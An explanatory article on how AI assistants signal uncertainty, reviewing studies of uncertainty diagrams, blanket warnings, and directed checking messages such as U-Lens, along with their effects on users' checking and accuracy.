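People who saw the diagram did less checking outside the answer. They clicked links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking independently. The diagram also laid out the reasoning more clearly, so its figures may not have caused the drop in checking.

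This group clicked and searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, a difference that wasn't significant in the group shown no uncertainty. But this group's answers were still no more accurate. The questions were hard to answer even with a search engine, and one participant who described checking carefully got only half of them right.

The findings on agreement and checking need replication. The researchers compared three uncertainty displays against no display on about ten measures, so one or two differences could look significant by chance. They also left the uncertainty figures uncalibrated to imitate what current systems might show, and better-calibrated figures could have different effects.

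Other studies of marking parts of an answer have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe one in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In another, colouring passages by how factual they were made answers easier to check and increased trust.

### Blanket warnings

Many chatbots display a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The warning appears with every answer, so it can't help readers tell a right answer from a wrong one.

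Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reader has time to check 25. If all 100 carry the same warning, the reader can only pick 25 at random and will find about 5 of the errors. If the assistant instead marks 25 answers as doubtful and 15 of those are wrong, the reader can check those 25 and find 15 errors. A marked answer then has a 60% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one about 7%, compared with 20% for every answer under the blanket warning.

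A warning can still inform a reader about the system as a whole. Someone who believes the assistant is always right would be better off expecting 20 errors in 100 answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which disclaimers about language models' limitations reduced excessive trust. But many people already know about these limitations. Many participants in their own study, including some who saw no uncertainty display, said they checked answers because they knew AI could be wrong.

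Advice to consult a professional can also be a blanket warning. In the screenshot experiment, the answer with the correct labetalol dose and the answer with the dangerous one both ended by recommending that the reader consult a healthcare professional. That is good advice for anyone taking the drug, but it didn't help readers see that one answer allowed three times the correct maximum.

### Messages that direct checking

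An assistant that can identify its doubt more precisely can say what to do about it. Compare two additions to the reply about the damaged house:

| Addition | Text | What the claims handler can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "Confidence: 55%." | Check the whole reply, or guess which part is doubtful |
| Directed message | "The cause is uncertain: burst pipe 55%, flood 35%. The plumber's report should settle it." | Request the report and leave the other claims for later |

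Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens, a system built on this idea. It ranks the most doubtful parts of a long answer by priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. These parts range from a single date to a passage. The comparison system only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, based on the same statistical estimate that U-Lens used for most of its list.

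Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each used both systems to check a long answer before passing it to a teammate. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each answer, participants could make five checks, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or questioning a model.

| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on claims with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
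| Correct judgements on checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

With U-Lens, participants finished faster, wasted almost no checks and wrote better notes. The difference in correct judgements was not statistically significant. They found the errors more efficiently, but it is less clear that they got better at recognising them once they had looked. The study also didn't report how many errors remained in the text they passed on, which would matter most to the teammate.

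It is hard to tell which part of U-Lens helped, because it differed from the sentence labels in its smaller targets, its ranking, its explanations and its suggested checks. The ranking alone might account for much of the time saved. Participants took the main suggested action in only 48% of their checks. But 10 of the 18 said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page, so the suggestions may have been useful even to people who checked another way.

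#### What a list of doubts leaves out

The main danger of a directed message is that readers ignore everything it doesn't mention. One participant said there was "no way" they would check a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Six participants worried that jumping between marked passages gave them a fragmented understanding of the text. If an answer has ten errors and the system lists six, a reader who checks only the list will miss the other four.

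More detail can also slow people down, even when it was meant to save them time. Eight of the 18 participants found the explanations too long or repetitive. One mainly wanted to know why the system had flagged something as wrong.

An uncertainty message can also direct people to the wrong problem. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the incorrect physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. The low-confidence version added that there might be "disagreement in the math world" and recommended double-checking the approach. There is no such disagreement, and someone looking for it could miss the mistake. A message to check the division would have been more useful, but a model that could identify the error could have corrected its answer.

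Directed messages are therefore most useful for doubts that the model can't resolve itself, such as a missing document, a fact only the user knows or a source it couldn't open. The plumber's report is a good example because the assistant can name it without knowing what it contains. The model can't give a specific warning about ordinary mistakes it doesn't notice, so for those a calibrated estimate from outside the model may be the better guide to what needs checking.

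The evidence for directed messages so far comes mostly from one small study of young adults, in which the message was one of several changes. A stronger test would give people the same doubtful claims with either a score alone or a score with instructions for checking, leave some errors unmarked, and count how many marked and unmarked errors went uncorrected. It would also measure outside checking, because people in the diagram study checked less when they saw more detail about the AI's doubts.

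In the meantime, an assistant can say what it has and hasn't checked. After naming the plumber's report, it could add: "I compared the excess with the policy. I haven't checked the advice about drying the wall." The handler then knows that the lack of a warning about the wall doesn't mean the advice is safe to follow.
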